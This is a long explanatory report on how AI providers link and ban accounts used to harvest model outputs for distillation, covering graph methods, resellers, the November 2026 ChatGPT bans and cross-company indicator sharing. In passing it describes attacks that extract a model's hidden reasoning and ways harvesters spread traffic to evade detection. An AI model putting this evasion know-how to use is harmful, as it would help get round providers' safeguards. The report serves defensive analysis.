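Some decisions still need a person, but people can't check every link. At one minute each, the 1.9 million matching pairs in the example would take one reviewer about 16 years of full-time work. It makes more sense for reviewers to examine whole clusters, especially the few accounts that connect two dense groups. They should also look at evidence the program didn't use to make the link. If the program wrongly linked accounts because they shared an address, a reviewer who sees only that address will probably make the same mistake.

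### Spreading suspicion from known accounts

If the provider already knows some harvesting accounts, it can search for others linked to them. In a simple version, each card, address or device gets a score equal to the share of its accounts that the provider has banned. A card that paid for four accounts, three of them banned, scores 0.75, while a university network with 3,000 accounts, three of them banned, scores 0.001. Other accounts then get scores from the cards, addresses and devices they use, and pass part of those scores on to whatever else they use. The score shrinks at every step, so accounts far from any banned one are barely affected.

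This method is safer than connected components because values that many accounts share automatically lose most of their influence. But if the provider wrongly bans an honest customer and then counts that account as known to be bad, the customer's colleagues will also look more suspicious, which can lead to further errors.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a case in which a link to a banned group was one of several clues. An account used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. Its logins traced back to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, which was the kind of business the clues had suggested.

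### Two systems built on friendships

Social networks have published the best measurements of graph methods. SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues introduced in 2012, spreads trust instead of suspicion. It assumes that an operator can easily make fake accounts befriend each other but can persuade relatively few real people to accept them as friends. The small number of friendships between the two groups limits how much trust reaches the fake accounts.

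SybilRank gives some trust to accounts that staff have checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so the new trust of account v is

T′(v) = Σ T(w) / d(w),

where the sum runs over v's friends w, and d(w) is the number of friends that w has. The process stops after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts. By then trust has reached most of the real users but little of it has crossed the bottleneck. If the process ran much longer, trust would even out and the difference would disappear. SybilRank finally divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

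Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff had been checking after user reports were fake. The 90% figure doesn't show how many fakes ranked higher and escaped, and that number could be large on other networks. Zhi Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese network, mostly befriended real users and rarely each other, the opposite of what SybilRank assumes.

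Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, which Teng Xu and colleagues described in 2021, calculates more than 20,000 features for each account. Many are statistics about the account's friends and about accounts and groups further out in the graph. These are much harder for an operator to manipulate than a profile, because they depend on the behaviour of thousands of other people.

Facebook had few human labels to train the system on, but many lower-quality automatic ones. It therefore trained a neural network on the automatic labels for several kinds of abuse at once, then used the features that network learned as input to a smaller model trained on the human labels. Xu and colleagues estimated that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what other methods had achieved.

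Deep Entity Classification classifies each account separately, using information about its neighbours. Because it doesn't form clusters, it can't chain thousands of unrelated accounts together, but it also doesn't show which accounts have the same operator.

Neither system transfers directly to an AI provider, because API customers have no reason to contact one another and so form no friendships to analyse. A provider could use shared cards and IP addresses instead, but SybilRank works because a friendship needs a real person's consent, which limits how many an operator can collect. An operator can share an IP address without anyone's consent, and using a popular VPN immediately links them to thousands of honest customers.

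Lone customers are also a problem, because a developer who works from home with a personal card may share nothing with any other account. Trust would never reach that developer, who would rank at the bottom beside the most careful Sybil accounts. Members of a business workspace have a relationship that someone had to approve, but an operator can create a workspace and fill it with accounts it controls.

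The approach behind Deep Entity Classification is easier to adapt. For example, a provider could take all the accounts with the same card issuer as a given account and calculate their average age, or the percentage it has banned. Facebook's 27% figure doesn't indicate how well this would work, because a provider can infer much less about a customer from their card issuer than from their friends.

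### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI described its defences on 20 November 2026. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company looks for connections in the features of both requests and accounts. If it finds a violation, it acts against the whole group, and it now does this to thousands of accounts a week. The article doesn't specify the features or how many must match.

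OpenAI published figures on how well it protects individual requests. In its own tests, attempts to extract the model's reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. There is no comparable figure for linking accounts. The number of accounts OpenAI acts against doesn't measure accuracy, because it would also rise if OpenAI wrongly linked more accounts belonging to unrelated people. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI also didn't disclose how often it blocks legitimate requests by mistake.

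In February, Anthropic mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and separate tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. In September, it added that it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It then tries to attribute the activity to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts one by one.

Attributing a group of accounts to one operator can reach accounts that bulk-registration patterns would miss. When Anthropic acted against a studio behind fake dating apps, it banned many throwaway organisations and the accounts the studio's employees held directly. But a mistaken attribution would affect every account in the group.

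In uncertain cases, Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This takes the place of the manual check that Fellegi and Sunter prescribed for pairs between the two thresholds. Honest customers are inconvenienced but keep their accounts.

The only error rate that Anthropic has published is for blocking requests, not for linking accounts. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. When a request is wrongly blocked, a customer loses one response, but one false link between two groups of accounts can lead to thousands of customers losing their accounts.

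Neither company appears to have published an error rate for its clusters, and a single rate could mislead. Suppose a provider bans 100 clusters. It is right about 99 of them, which have 50 accounts each, but the last contains the accounts of 5,000 unrelated customers who share one gateway. The provider could truthfully report that 99% of its clusters were correct, although about half of the accounts it banned belonged to honest customers.

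Successful appeals give only a rough estimate of how many links are false, as in the Twitter study. 机器之心 reported that many users in the November wave of OpenAI bans received no email about the ban, which is where the appeal link normally appears. Missed links are even harder to count because nobody complains about them. A provider could buy sets of accounts from resellers, as the Twitter researchers did. Each set would have a known common source, so the provider could check how many of its accounts the system had already linked.

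## Telling a harvester from a reseller's other customers

When a reseller spreads every customer's requests across its whole pool of accounts, a provider can use shared payment cards, networks and schedules to identify the reseller, but not the customer who is harvesting. To find that customer, the provider has to sort requests instead of accounts.

### A pool of 1,000 accounts

Suppose a reseller has 1,000 accounts and 300 customers, and each account sends 100 requests a day. One customer is a harvester who sends 30% of the total, or 30,000 requests. The other 299 send about 234 each. The reseller's software picks an account at random for each request and keeps the accounts' totals equal.

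An average account then carries 30 harvesting requests a day and 70 other requests from about 63 different people. The mix varies a little by chance, but 96% of accounts carry between 21 and 39 harvesting requests. The accounts also share the reseller's cards, servers and timetable. The provider can't pick out one account as the harvester's, because the harvester's requests are spread across all of them.

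Setting a limit on harvesting requests per account doesn't help, even if the provider can recognise every such request. If the provider bans accounts that send more than 20 harvesting requests in a day, it closes about 98% of the pool, and practically all 300 customers lose access. If it raises the limit to 40, it closes about 1% of the pool, which barely affects the harvester.

Suppose the provider ignores the accounts and groups the day's 100,000 requests by wording. If the harvester uses one prompt template, its 30,000 requests form a single group, 128 times as large as an average customer's total for the day.

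The sorting can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of the harvester's requests and wrongly includes 1% of everyone else's. The group then contains 27,000 harvesting requests and 700 others, so 97% of it is correct. The provider could refuse to answer requests in the group, and honest customers would each lose only two or three responses a day on average. But it shouldn't treat a single request in the group as evidence that the sender is a harvester, because on any given day the group would include requests from about 90% of honest customers.

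A harvester is hardest for the provider to detect when the reseller spreads the harvester's requests evenly across its accounts. Some resellers may instead keep each customer on a few accounts, because this preserves the caching discount on long coding sessions. A few accounts would then carry mostly harvesting, and checks on single accounts would work again.

### Sorting requests by customer

Long conversations are the easiest to piece together, because each new request includes the model's earlier responses, and a response of several hundred words is practically unique. If a request from one account contains a response that the provider generated for another account, the same customer probably sent both requests, unless someone copied or published the conversation.

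OpenAI already checks conversation histories for a different purpose. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI ties GPT-6.2's hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier turn, OpenAI discards the reasoning that followed. This makes the reasoning harder to extract in another conversation, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI also uses the check to link requests across accounts.

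A provider that traces continuing conversations learns more about honest programmers than about harvesters, because a harvesting program that sends 30,000 separate questions produces 30,000 one-turn conversations with nothing to join them. The provider could still use this method to set aside the long sessions, then search the rest for templates.

A provider can use code to link one customer's sessions. Coding agents send file names, folder paths and parts of the program they are working on, so two sessions that edit the same unpublished file probably belong to one person or team. Two sessions that edit the same popular open-source project are much weaker evidence, since thousands of strangers may be working on it.

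Language is an even weaker clue to which customer sent a request. If 240 of the 300 customers write in Chinese, knowing that a request is in Chinese rules out only 60 of them. Language is more useful for detecting that an account has several users. An account that sends Vietnamese tax questions, a Russian student's essay and a Chinese company's code within ten minutes probably has more than one user, although a translation agency might look similar.

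Anthropic can evidently tell apart some customers who share an account, since it counted more than a dozen behind the relay in the orthopoxvirus case. The relay's payment records would not have distinguished them, so Anthropic presumably used something in the requests.

Some identifying information passes through a proxy because the customer's software puts it in the prompt, as with Claude Code's altered date line. An intermediary can also supply information deliberately. According to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet 字母榜, OpenAI lets customers attach a safety identifier to requests, which distinguishes end users without revealing who they are. Without it, OpenAI sees a single caller behind an intermediary's key and can only act against the whole key.

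In the example, accurate identifiers would show one user sending 30,000 requests a day and 299 users sending a few hundred each. A dishonest reseller could omit the identifiers or give the harvester a new one every few minutes.

| Feature | What it can group | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Separate prompts from one program | Anthropic described it in February 2026 |
| Marker added by client software | Requests from similar software or settings | Claude Code carried one for about three months in 2026 |
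| Safety identifier | One end user's requests, if the intermediary is honest | OpenAI offers it to customers |
| Continuing conversation | Turns of one session | OpenAI checks histories to protect reasoning, but use for linking is unconfirmed |
| Code repository | Sessions on one project | Unconfirmed |
| Language | Little by itself | Unconfirmed |

A large group of similar requests may also come from benchmarking. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) permit customers to evaluate and benchmark its models if they don't use the results to train a substitute, so the customer with 30% of the traffic might be a model-testing company.

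Sorting requests by customer can also hide a harvester. If a provider correctly separated the people whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude, it would see thousands of small, ordinary customers. To recognise Moonshot, it would need evidence that their requests all came through the same company.

### Who gets caught by mistake

Some honest people end up in a harvesting cluster because the provider has mistakenly linked accounts run by different operators. But the link may be correct for a reseller's customers, because their requests did pass through the harvester's pool, even though they harvested nothing.

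A developer who buys access from a transfer station may lose only some time or prepaid credit when the provider bans a pool account. Someone who bought a ready-made account from a merchant may lose months of conversations if the provider bans it.

Shared team plans are harder to judge. Strangers in China split the cost of a plan and take a seat each, which they call carpooling (拼车). One person pays the provider for all the seats, and if one member resells access, the others share the reseller's payment record and workspace. A small company with ten employees on a team plan leaves similar records.

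A student may use the same campus network and type of laptop as classmates who have sold their accounts. An agency's clients may share its payment card with one client who is harvesting model outputs.

An authorised intermediary most closely resembles a transfer station, because both can serve hundreds of unrelated customers through a few keys and one set of servers. The provider may be unable to tell them apart by their traffic, so it has to know which intermediaries it has approved.

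### The ChatGPT bans of November 2026

Reports of sudden ChatGPT bans spread on 7 and 8 November 2026. Most of what is known about the bans comes from the people who lost their accounts.

凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan who was told that their account was linked to one OpenAI had closed earlier. The subscriber denied ever owning or using another account, appealed, and was rejected about an hour later. If the report is accurate, OpenAI does ban people because of links to other accounts, but the report doesn't show whether this link was wrong.

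Another Pro user found their account deactivated without a warning or an email. The user belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity work and logged in with a physical security key. They guessed that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban.

第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that many users who said they had followed the rules lost accounts because of links to banned ones. It also says, without naming a source, that OpenAI selected the accounts automatically in batches and didn't review them individually. Its industry sources mention an official OpenAI document on card and device limits, but the help index didn't list one.

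Users and journalists suggested reasons for the bans, including resale, distillation, the reported device limits and the new usage policy due later that month. 机器之心 called these explanations speculation. It also found people with several personal accounts that still worked, so having more than one account evidently didn't always lead to a ban.

OpenAI confirmed much less. Its support account replied to one complaint by explaining how to appeal, but gave no reason for the ban. 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI had made no announcement about a mass ban and published no total. 凤凰网科技 cautioned that the known cases didn't prove the bans were part of a single operation.

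The number of linked accounts that OpenAI closes each week rose sharply in the summer and now ranges from thousands to tens of thousands, according to 日本時事新聞. The increase makes the users' reports of linked bans more plausible, but OpenAI didn't connect its figures to the November complaints. If it closed 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% of the closures were mistakes, 200 honest customers would lose their accounts.

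### How appeals work

A banned ChatGPT user can appeal through the link in the ban email or, if no email arrived, through OpenAI's appeal form or help centre. The support account said it couldn't handle appeals on the public forum because they involve private account information. OpenAI promises in its usage policies to "work to make things right" after a mistake.

新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI banned a security researcher, who posts as @log4j, for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been using OpenAI's models to study the software of a Samsung television they owned. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account, said it had been "incorrectly deactivated", and apologised. By then the ban had caused a public argument about whether OpenAI allowed reverse engineering, so other users may not get the same attention.

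In that case, which involved no link to another account, the researcher knew what OpenAI objected to and could explain it. A customer accused of a link to a stranger's account may not know whether the link is a shared card, device or VPN server, and can't easily prove that they don't control the other account.

OpenAI would make such appeals much fairer if it disclosed the type of link. An agency told that its accounts share a payment card could explain that it pays for its clients. But a reseller told the same thing would know which record to change next time. As a reasonable compromise, OpenAI could ask customers for evidence of who they are and how they use the account, and have a reviewer compare it with the undisclosed link. That takes longer than an automatic rejection and requires staff, but it gives an honest customer questions to answer.

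### Whether to close the whole pool

One view is that the provider doesn't need to find the harvester, because unauthorised resale already breaks its terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to share an individual login among users, or to "resell or lease access" to an account. Under this view, a provider that proves resale may close all 1,000 accounts in the example, even if nobody used them for distillation.

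The argument is stronger if the reseller sells its logs. OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to supply its models' outputs to others for training a competing model, even if the outputs came from ordinary use. A reseller that sold every conversation to an AI developer for that purpose would therefore be a harvester itself, and all 100,000 of the pool's daily requests would be part of the harvest. But the provider can't observe those sales, and the reports of systematic log sales in China remain unverified.

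The opposing view is that closing the pool punishes 299 people for what one customer did. Some may not know they are using a reseller. The engineer who believed Moonshot's own model was answering had no reason to check Anthropic's terms. A person whose stolen API key ended up in a pool has not broken any resale rule.

Both arguments depend on who owns the accounts. If the reseller opened them under false names, its customers have no claim on the provider to keep them open, and their complaint is with the reseller they paid. The provider then has a strong case for closing the accounts, whatever most of the customers were doing.

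The case for a ban is much weaker when an account's owner is honest. If someone stole the owner's key, the provider should replace the key rather than ban the account. A student who shares a network with resellers hasn't resold anything, so the provider needs evidence from the student's own account, such as dozens of unrelated conversations running at once. Even then, it should rule out a university gateway or a permitted business use before banning the account.

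Blocking harvesting requests while the provider investigates would do less harm than closing every linked account. But the harvester can see which prompts fail and adjust them, and the reseller stays in business. A provider may accept that for a few days to avoid banning a university, but it has little reason to do so for accounts it knows the reseller created.

### Approval for intermediaries

OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, require intermediaries to get approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A company doesn't need approval just for building a model into its own app.

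EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that the rule covers model routers and AI gateways. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safety standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. 字母榜 interprets coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned by one service shouldn't be able to continue on another.

This makes the company with the best records responsible for finding the harvester. In the example, the reseller knows which customer pays for 30,000 requests a day, while OpenAI has to infer from the text of the requests which ones came from that customer. An approved intermediary could suspend that customer without affecting the other 299.

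The rule also makes it easier to close an unapproved pool, because OpenAI no longer has to show that the service breaks any other rule. But it may catch honest small companies that run a gateway and haven't heard of the requirement. The policy sets no time limit for a review, and its exception for apps is hard to apply in some cases. For example, a chat app that passes users' prompts to the model almost unchanged gives them nearly the same access as a gateway.

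Some intermediaries will find the duties hard to meet. 字母榜 discusses b.ai, a service started by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun (孙宇晨), which had passed two million users by early July. Customers can log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously, so b.ai may struggle to investigate them or keep banned users out. OpenRouter, a large American router, seems better placed to obtain approval.

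Even an approved intermediary has to recognise when several of its customer accounts belong to one operator. If the harvester in the example opened 128 accounts with the reseller and divided its requests among them, each account would send about 234 a day, the same as an ordinary customer. The intermediary would then have to link those accounts through its own payment, network and timing records.

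## What banning a cluster achieves, and what companies must share

A provider that has found 50 harvesting accounts can close them immediately or leave them open while it looks for the rest. Closing them stops some of the harvesting but gives the operator a clue about how the provider found them. Waiting avoids giving that clue but lets the harvesting continue.

### Banning at once or mapping the cluster first

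Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts that each send 100 requests a day, and the provider has found 50 of them. If the provider delays any ban until it has found the others, and that takes two weeks, the operator collects 1.4 million more exchanges. Banning the 50 known accounts immediately would have prevented at most 70,000 of those exchanges, and fewer if the operator replaced the accounts. Waiting therefore gives the operator at most 70,000 extra exchanges, provided that the provider does find the other 950 accounts.

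The operator learns most from fast bans. If accounts close within minutes of sending a certain prompt, the prompt is the most likely cause. The cause is harder to identify when a thousand accounts close on one day, weeks after they did anything unusual, because it could be a card, a proxy network, a template or a combination. Video game companies often ban cheaters in waves for this reason. The operator can still learn from a mass ban by checking which accounts survived and what they had in common.

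In OpenAI's July case, about four weeks passed between the first activity and the final disruption. OpenAI hasn't said whether it waited on purpose or needed the time to understand the activity. Most of the suspicious users appeared in the last few days, so a ban in early July would have caught only a small part of the group. Johnson reports that OpenAI also tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that exposed the model's reasoning. 新智元 dates the fix to September, so for some weeks the bans may have been the main obstacle to a second attempt.

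Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, which Anthropic said gave it "unprecedented visibility." It didn't say how long it left the accounts open after detecting them, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the 13 million exchanges it let through while it watched.

Waiting is hardest to justify when the outputs are dangerous or the campaign is nearly finished. A provider can also limit what the campaign collects without banning anyone. According to 许, Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. The altered responses that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend would have a similar purpose, but they would harm an honest customer whom the provider had linked by mistake, and the customer might not notice.

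### What a ban costs the operator

An account that costs c and sends q requests a day for d days adds

c / (qd)

to the cost of each request. The table uses an invented price of $5 per account and 100 requests a day.

| Provider closes the account after | Requests sent | Account cost per request | Accounts needed for ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 2,000 | $0.0025 | 5,000 |
| 5 days | 500 | $0.01 | 20,000 |
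| 1 day | 100 | $0.05 | 100,000 |
| 2 hours | about 8 | about $0.60 | 1.2 million |

Whether these amounts matter depends on the price of the tokens. Suppose the provider charges $25 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token response with its reasoning written out costs $0.05, ignoring the prompt. A ban after 20 days raises the operator's cost by 5%, and a ban after one day doubles it. A long coding task with 40,000 output tokens costs $1, so even a ban after one day adds only 5%.

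Resellers are less able to absorb the cost of accounts. A transfer station that sells the 2,000-token response at the usual 86% discount receives $0.007 for it, which doesn't cover $0.05 for accounts. It has to raise its prices, find accounts that last longer, or close. Fast bans could therefore drive out many resellers while barely affecting an AI developer that pays full price for its tokens.

What a ban costs the operator also depends on the type of account. If the operator pays $200 for a monthly subscription and sends 1,000 requests a day, each request costs less than a cent over the full month. A ban on the first evening raises that to $0.20, unless the provider refunds the fee. A stolen API key may have cost the operator almost nothing, and its owner pays for the tokens, so revoking the key wastes little of the operator's money.

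An operator who expects a quick ban can send requests faster. The formula depends on qd, the number of requests an account sends before it closes, so an account that sends 2,000 requests in its first day costs the same per request as one that sends 100 a day for 20 days. But the US advisory lists new accounts that immediately run at full speed among its warning signs, so volume checks and fast bans work better together than either does alone.

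### Deterrence or delay

Bans deter an operator only if they make a response cost more than it is worth to the operator, or more than a similar response costs elsewhere. At $0.05 per response for tokens and $0.05 for accounts, ten million responses would cost $1 million. That would stop a student or a small start-up, but a company that trains large models spends far more than that on chips and might think the responses well worth the price.

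The supply of accounts may limit an operator more than their price does. Suppose the operator can get 500 new accounts a day. If each lasts 20 days, the pool grows quickly and the operator collects ten million exchanges in about 20 days. If each lasts one day, the operator never has more than 500 accounts at once and needs 200 days. That delay is worth having even if the operator eventually collects everything, because after 200 days the provider has probably released a better model and the operator's rivals may have advanced too.

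Blocking requests can raise costs much more than banning accounts, at least for hidden reasoning. If only a share s of attempts succeeds, and the provider charges p for every attempt, each success costs the operator

(p + c / (qd)) / s.

In OpenAI's own tests of attacks on earlier reasoning, the success rate s fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. If the price per attempt p is $0.05 and accounts last 20 days, that drop would raise the cost of one success from about $0.10 to about $26. Banning accounts after one day instead of 20 would less than double the cost. The calculation assumes that blocked attempts cost as much as successful ones. 许 reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026, but only where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

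None of this raises the price of ordinary responses, for which s is close to 1. A harvester content with visible answers and reasoning summaries still pays only for tokens and accounts.

### What the published results measure

According to 新智元, OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week to make distillers get less data, more slowly and at higher cost. The number of bans doesn't show whether this is working. Replacing 30,000 accounts at $5 each would cost $150,000, split among all the operators that lost accounts.

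The number of banned accounts can even move in the wrong direction. If OpenAI began banning harvesting accounts after one day instead of 20, and the operators kept collecting at the same rate, it would ban 20 times as many accounts without preventing any exchanges. If the operators then gave up, bans would fall to almost nothing even though OpenAI had stopped the campaign.

Anthropic published a more useful measure in October 2026, when it wrote that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes more specific wording: the number of reasoning tokens they extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". So the figure covers Claude's reasoning, not all the responses that distillers collect.

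Account bans are only one of the methods behind it. 许 describes several others that Anthropic introduced:

- API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier context of a conversation with certain models, a common way to coax out reasoning.
- Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5.
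- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts at extraction and repairs responses that leak.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It hasn't said how much of the fall came from the bans, and the restrictions on reasoning could plausibly have caused most of it without linking. To measure the effect of linking, Anthropic would have to ban some clusters and leave comparable ones open for a time, with every other defence unchanged.

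The estimate has other gaps. 日本時事新聞 specifies that it covers extraction on Anthropic's own platform, so it may leave out harvesting through cloud companies. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a harvester who found a better disguise would drop out of the total. Still, better disguises are unlikely to explain all of a fall of at least 90% within a few weeks.

Losing the full reasoning clearly hurts a harvester, but 99% less reasoning doesn't mean 99% less benefit. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. OpenAI found a similar gap on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores as 36.0% with full reasoning and 26.2% with summaries with the largest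 thinking budget. With a much smaller budget, the score was higher with summaries, at 18.0% against 13.6% with full reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning can close the gap.

### Counting what comes back

A provider can judge a ban better by measuring how much harvesting returns, and how soon. Suppose a cluster sends 100,000 requests a day, the provider bans every account in it, and the operator rebuilds at a steady pace over ten days. The ban prevents about 500,000 requests, or five days' worth. Repeating it every month would prevent about a sixth of the requests. If the provider also blocked the card supplier and the proxy network, and rebuilding then took 60 days, monthly bans would prevent about three quarters.

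The best public data on replacement still comes from the Twitter study, in which merchants were selling many working accounts again two weeks after the mass ban. AI companies could run the same test by buying accounts from resellers before and after a ban. They could also track the resellers' prices, which should rise if accounts have become scarce.

To measure how much activity returns after a ban, the provider has to recognise the operator again. That is easy if the new accounts send the same template as the old ones. Otherwise, the provider may record the same operator as a new cluster and conclude that the ban worked. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts would have looked like a success to anyone watching only the first pool.

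### When the harvest moves to another company

Some of the traffic that one company turns away may go to its competitors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarises a December report in The Information, which cited two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions. They said that Chinese developers were harvesting Google's newest models, and that DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences. Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their own defences shortly before the report.

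The timing fits displacement, but AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour, and Gemini 4 would attract harvesters anyway because it is new and strong. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also list Gemini models among those that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had already distilled, so Google is not a new target.

The agencies say the Chinese companies want the best features of each American model, so a stronger defence at Anthropic protects whatever only Claude does well, even if other providers are less protected. If models were interchangeable, a harvester would use the least protected provider. Two companies could raise the cost of a useful response to $10, and the harvester would pay ten cents at a third.

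Each company also has a financial reason to leave the work to others, because harvesters pay for their tokens. According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing distillers' traffic. If the average price were $5 per million tokens, an invented figure, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million. A competitor that did nothing would save the cost of the defences and might collect some of that revenue.

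### Seeing a fraction of the campaign

Many campaigns use several providers from the start. The agencies' lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot include models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each of the other four accused companies allegedly used models from at least two American developers. The lists contain errors, but this pattern would hold unless a great many entries were wrong.

Splitting a campaign across companies weakens detection methods that depend on cluster size. Suppose an operator has 450 accounts, 150 at each of three companies, and each company ignores clusters of fewer than 200 to avoid mistakes, as Facebook's SynchroTrap did. None of the companies would find anything, although the campaign has more than twice the minimum number of accounts. Limits on accounts per payment card have the same weakness. If each company allows three accounts per card, one card can pay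 for nine.

Different companies may also hold different evidence about a single request. A cloud company knows who paid, while the model's developer knows what a harvesting template looks like. An aggregator may know which of its customers sent the prompt.

Companies could share several kinds of indicator, meaning a piece of technical evidence that others can search for.

| Indicator | What another company can do with it | Main weakness |
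|---|---|---|
| IP address or proxy network | Find accounts that connected from the same place | Soon passes to other users |
| Hashed payment card | Find accounts with the same payer | Useless if the operator has a different card for each company |
| Prompt template | Search for the same program's requests | May contain customers' text, and changes when reworded |
| Client trace | Find the same software | Honest users may run it too |
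| Extraction technique | Test and repair its own models | Doesn't identify anyone |

Comparing one company's banned clusters with another's accounts is much more informative than comparing their ordinary customer lists. A match between customer lists means very little, because plenty of people pay for ChatGPT and Claude with the same card. But if Anthropic had banned accounts on 500 cards, and 430 of those cards also paid for OpenAI accounts that opened in the same week, OpenAI would have good reason to examine those accounts.

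### Comparing lists without handing them over

The simplest way for two companies to compare payment card numbers or IP addresses is to hash them with the same function and exchange the hashes. But the recipient can hash guesses and look for matches, as with hashed prompts. An ordinary graphics card can hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in seconds. In a 16-digit card number, if the first eight digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit, there are ten million possible numbers for each eight-digit prefix.

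Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but the companies that hold the key can still guess. The companies also have to agree on the calculation. A payment processor may produce different card fingerprints for different merchants, and then two companies' codes wouldn't match even for the same card.

Private set intersection solves the guessing problem more thoroughly. It lets two companies find the items they have in common without revealing the others. In one version, company A has a secret number a and company B has a secret number b. They turn each item x into a number h(x) and do all arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

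1. A raises each of its items to the power a and sends the results to B.
2. B raises those to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own items to the power b and sends them.
3. A raises B's items to the power a and looks for matches.

An item that both companies hold ends up as h(x)ᵃᵇ whichever company raises it to a power first, because the order of the powers doesn't matter. For example, let h(x) be 4, the prime 23, a = 3 and b = 5. A computes 4³, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and sends 18 to B. B then computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. If B goes first, it computes 4⁵, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to A. A then computes 12³, which also leaves 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither company can feasibly work out the other's items from what it receives.

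A learns which of its items B also has, and how long B's list is. The method doesn't stop A from filling its list with guesses, so B has to limit the length of A's list or require proof that the items are real. The method also finds only exact matches, so it works well for card numbers but would miss a template with one changed word. For templates, companies could exchange MinHash lists, which tolerate small changes but reveal more about the text.

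### What stands in the way

European privacy law can treat an IP address as personal data, and hashing it doesn't necessarily change that if someone can still link the hash to a person. The law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use such data, but a company would still have to justify each type of data it shared. Sending a competitor every customer's hashed card number would be much harder to justify than sending only those from a banned cluster, and sharing prompts would be harder still.

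Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Telling a rival that an address took part in an extraction campaign seems close to what they had in mind. An agreement among the companies not to sell to a particular customer is riskier, because it could look like a boycott. The companies would be safer if each checked the evidence against its own records and then decided for itself whether to sell to the customer.

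Rivalry probably discourages sharing as much as the law does. A competitor can learn from a list of harvesting templates which of a model's skills others most want to copy. Indicators can also reveal how many customers a company has in a region, or how badly it was hit. Each additional recipient makes it more likely that the operator will find out which signals to change.

Companies that rely on old indicators miss current campaign traffic and block unrelated users. Suppose half of the addresses in a proxy network change hands every three days. After 12 days, only one in 16 would still belong to the campaign, and a company that blocked the whole list would mostly block strangers. Shared indicators therefore need a date, an expiry date and a note on how the sender obtained them. Without the note, an honest customer could lose accounts at three companies because of one company's mistake.

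### What companies share now

The main industry body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in February, aimed to raise awareness of adversarial distillation without discouraging legitimate uses, including distillation that a developer has authorised. According to Johnson, OpenAI shared information about the July incident with the Forum and said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. This kind of information is the easiest to share because a technique can be described without customer data. The description also stays useful until everyone has fixed the weakness.

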